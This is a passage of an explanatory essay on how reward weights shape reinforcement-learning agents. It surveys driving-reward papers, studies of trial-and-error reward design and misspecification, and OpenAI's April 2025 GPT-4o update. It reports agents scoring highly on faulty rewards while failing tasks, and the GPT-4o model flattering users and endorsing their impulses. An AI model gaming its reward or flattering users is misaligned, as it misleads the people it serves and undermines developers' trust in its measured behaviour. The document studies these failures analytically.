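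*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a reward that subtracts 200 points for a collision, adds 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, and subtracts 10 points for every step above 8 metres per second. A collision cancels the speed reward from 25 steps at 8 metres per second, and its penalty equals that for 20 steps of speeding. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as is usual in this simulator, 25 steps take 2.5 seconds.

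*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps these weights and adds two more terms. It explains that collisions get a large penalty because avoiding them matters most, and that the car may even leave its lane to prevent one. The penalty for being more than 2 metres from the lane's centre is only 1 point per step, because with a larger penalty the car tended to wait for the episode to run out. That weight reflects what kept training going, so we can't read it as a judgement of how bad it is to leave the lane.

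Other weights come from earlier papers. *SECANT* (2021) adopted a reward that gives 1 point per metre along a highway, with a weight of 1 on steering and 0.0001 on collisions. The collision weight multiplies the impulse in newton-seconds. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 10 metres per second has an impulse of 15,000 newton-seconds and loses 1.5 points, the reward for only 1.5 metres of progress. *SECANT* says that its main focus was how well agents cope with unfamiliar visual conditions, not more sophisticated rewards.

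Some papers on language models, such as *Quark Medical Alignment* and *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, also give reasons for their normalization. But readers may still learn little about the model's behaviour from a published weight, as Liu and colleagues showed by sweeping length weights.

### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

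They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

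A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have described the task exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Nearly all participants (97%) chose a more elaborate reward. Of the 30, 16 submitted a reward that made the wrong policy optimal in at least some grid layouts.

One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty.

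| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 points at almost every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, then walks back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns about 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

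Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. This is much the same mistake as reading weights as importance. A rating puts the states in order, but the agent adds up the rewards, so the sizes of the numbers and the time spent in each state also matter.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward from the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 or more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps per episode. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because a participant with several discarded rewards had several chances to be counted, and nobody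 had asked participants for a reward that worked with other algorithms.

Their computer experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Random variation between runs would lower these correlations somewhat, but Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times and the differences remained. For example, when the reward was 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in the other three states, agents did at least four times as well at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

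If a designer keeps whichever weights train best, those weights depend partly on settings unrelated to her priorities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The agent then acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations instead of taking the reward literally.

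### The right components with the wrong weights

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when training succeeds on a badly weighted reward, which the audits don't show. For traffic control, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing, they chose a true reward and trained agents on faulty versions of it, nine in all. Four had the right components with the wrong weights. The others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or covered too small an area.

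They then varied the agents' capabilities, mainly by using larger neural networks, and checked whether the true reward fell as the faulty one rose.

| Misweighted reward | Did the true reward fall? |
| --- | --- |
| Traffic, penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic, penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic, weight on health too small | No |
| Atari game, weight on smooth movement too small | No |

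Of the five rewards with other faults, four led to a fall.

The delivery robot example shows how greater capability can make a wrong weight more harmful. Suppose the true rate is 3 parcels per kilowatt-hour, but the designer sets it at a quarter of a parcel. An agent that can't learn D or E learns C, which scores 28 at the true rate. A more capable agent learns E, which scores 18. But if greater capability also lets the agent deliver more parcels on the same energy, its true score can rise despite the wrong weight.

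These four cases don't show that bad weights are usually harmless. Pan and colleagues chose the size of each error, and a larger one might have changed the result. A "no" in the table means only that the true reward didn't fall as agents became more capable, and those agents may still have done worse than agents trained on the true reward. In the Atari game, the true reward rose at first but fell when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer.

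*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions that language models wrote for 20 robot-hand tasks using two methods, Eureka and URDP. It found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal. Another 10.4% and 4.7%, respectively, let agents score highly while failing the task. These rates come from researchers promoting a rival method and don't separate wrong weights from other faults.

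### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It says that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

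This fits the arithmetic of weighted sums. Suppose a model trains on one reward, and the developers add a second, uncorrelated reward with the same weight and standard deviation. Under GRPO, the first reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71, even though its weight hasn't changed.

But OpenAI doesn't give the weights, the normalization or the training algorithm, and it describes no experiment that changed only the weighting. It calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If it did so here, the new signal was itself part of the problem, and a different weight would only have limited the damage. The claim that relative weighting caused the sycophancy is therefore a plausible inference.

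Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics". The passages it quotes in support say only that the company added a signal and that the primary signal lost influence. Both could be true even if OpenAI did not increase any existing weight.

The case is also not evidence that OpenAI wanted a more flattering model. Its offline evaluations and its tests with a small group of users looked good, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users seemed to like it. The public learned about the reward signals only because the failure was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update and explain it, so we can't tell from this case how often a new signal weakens an old one unnoticed.

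OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measurements look good. A high score from users could then no longer offset a serious fault in behaviour the way it can in a weighted sum.
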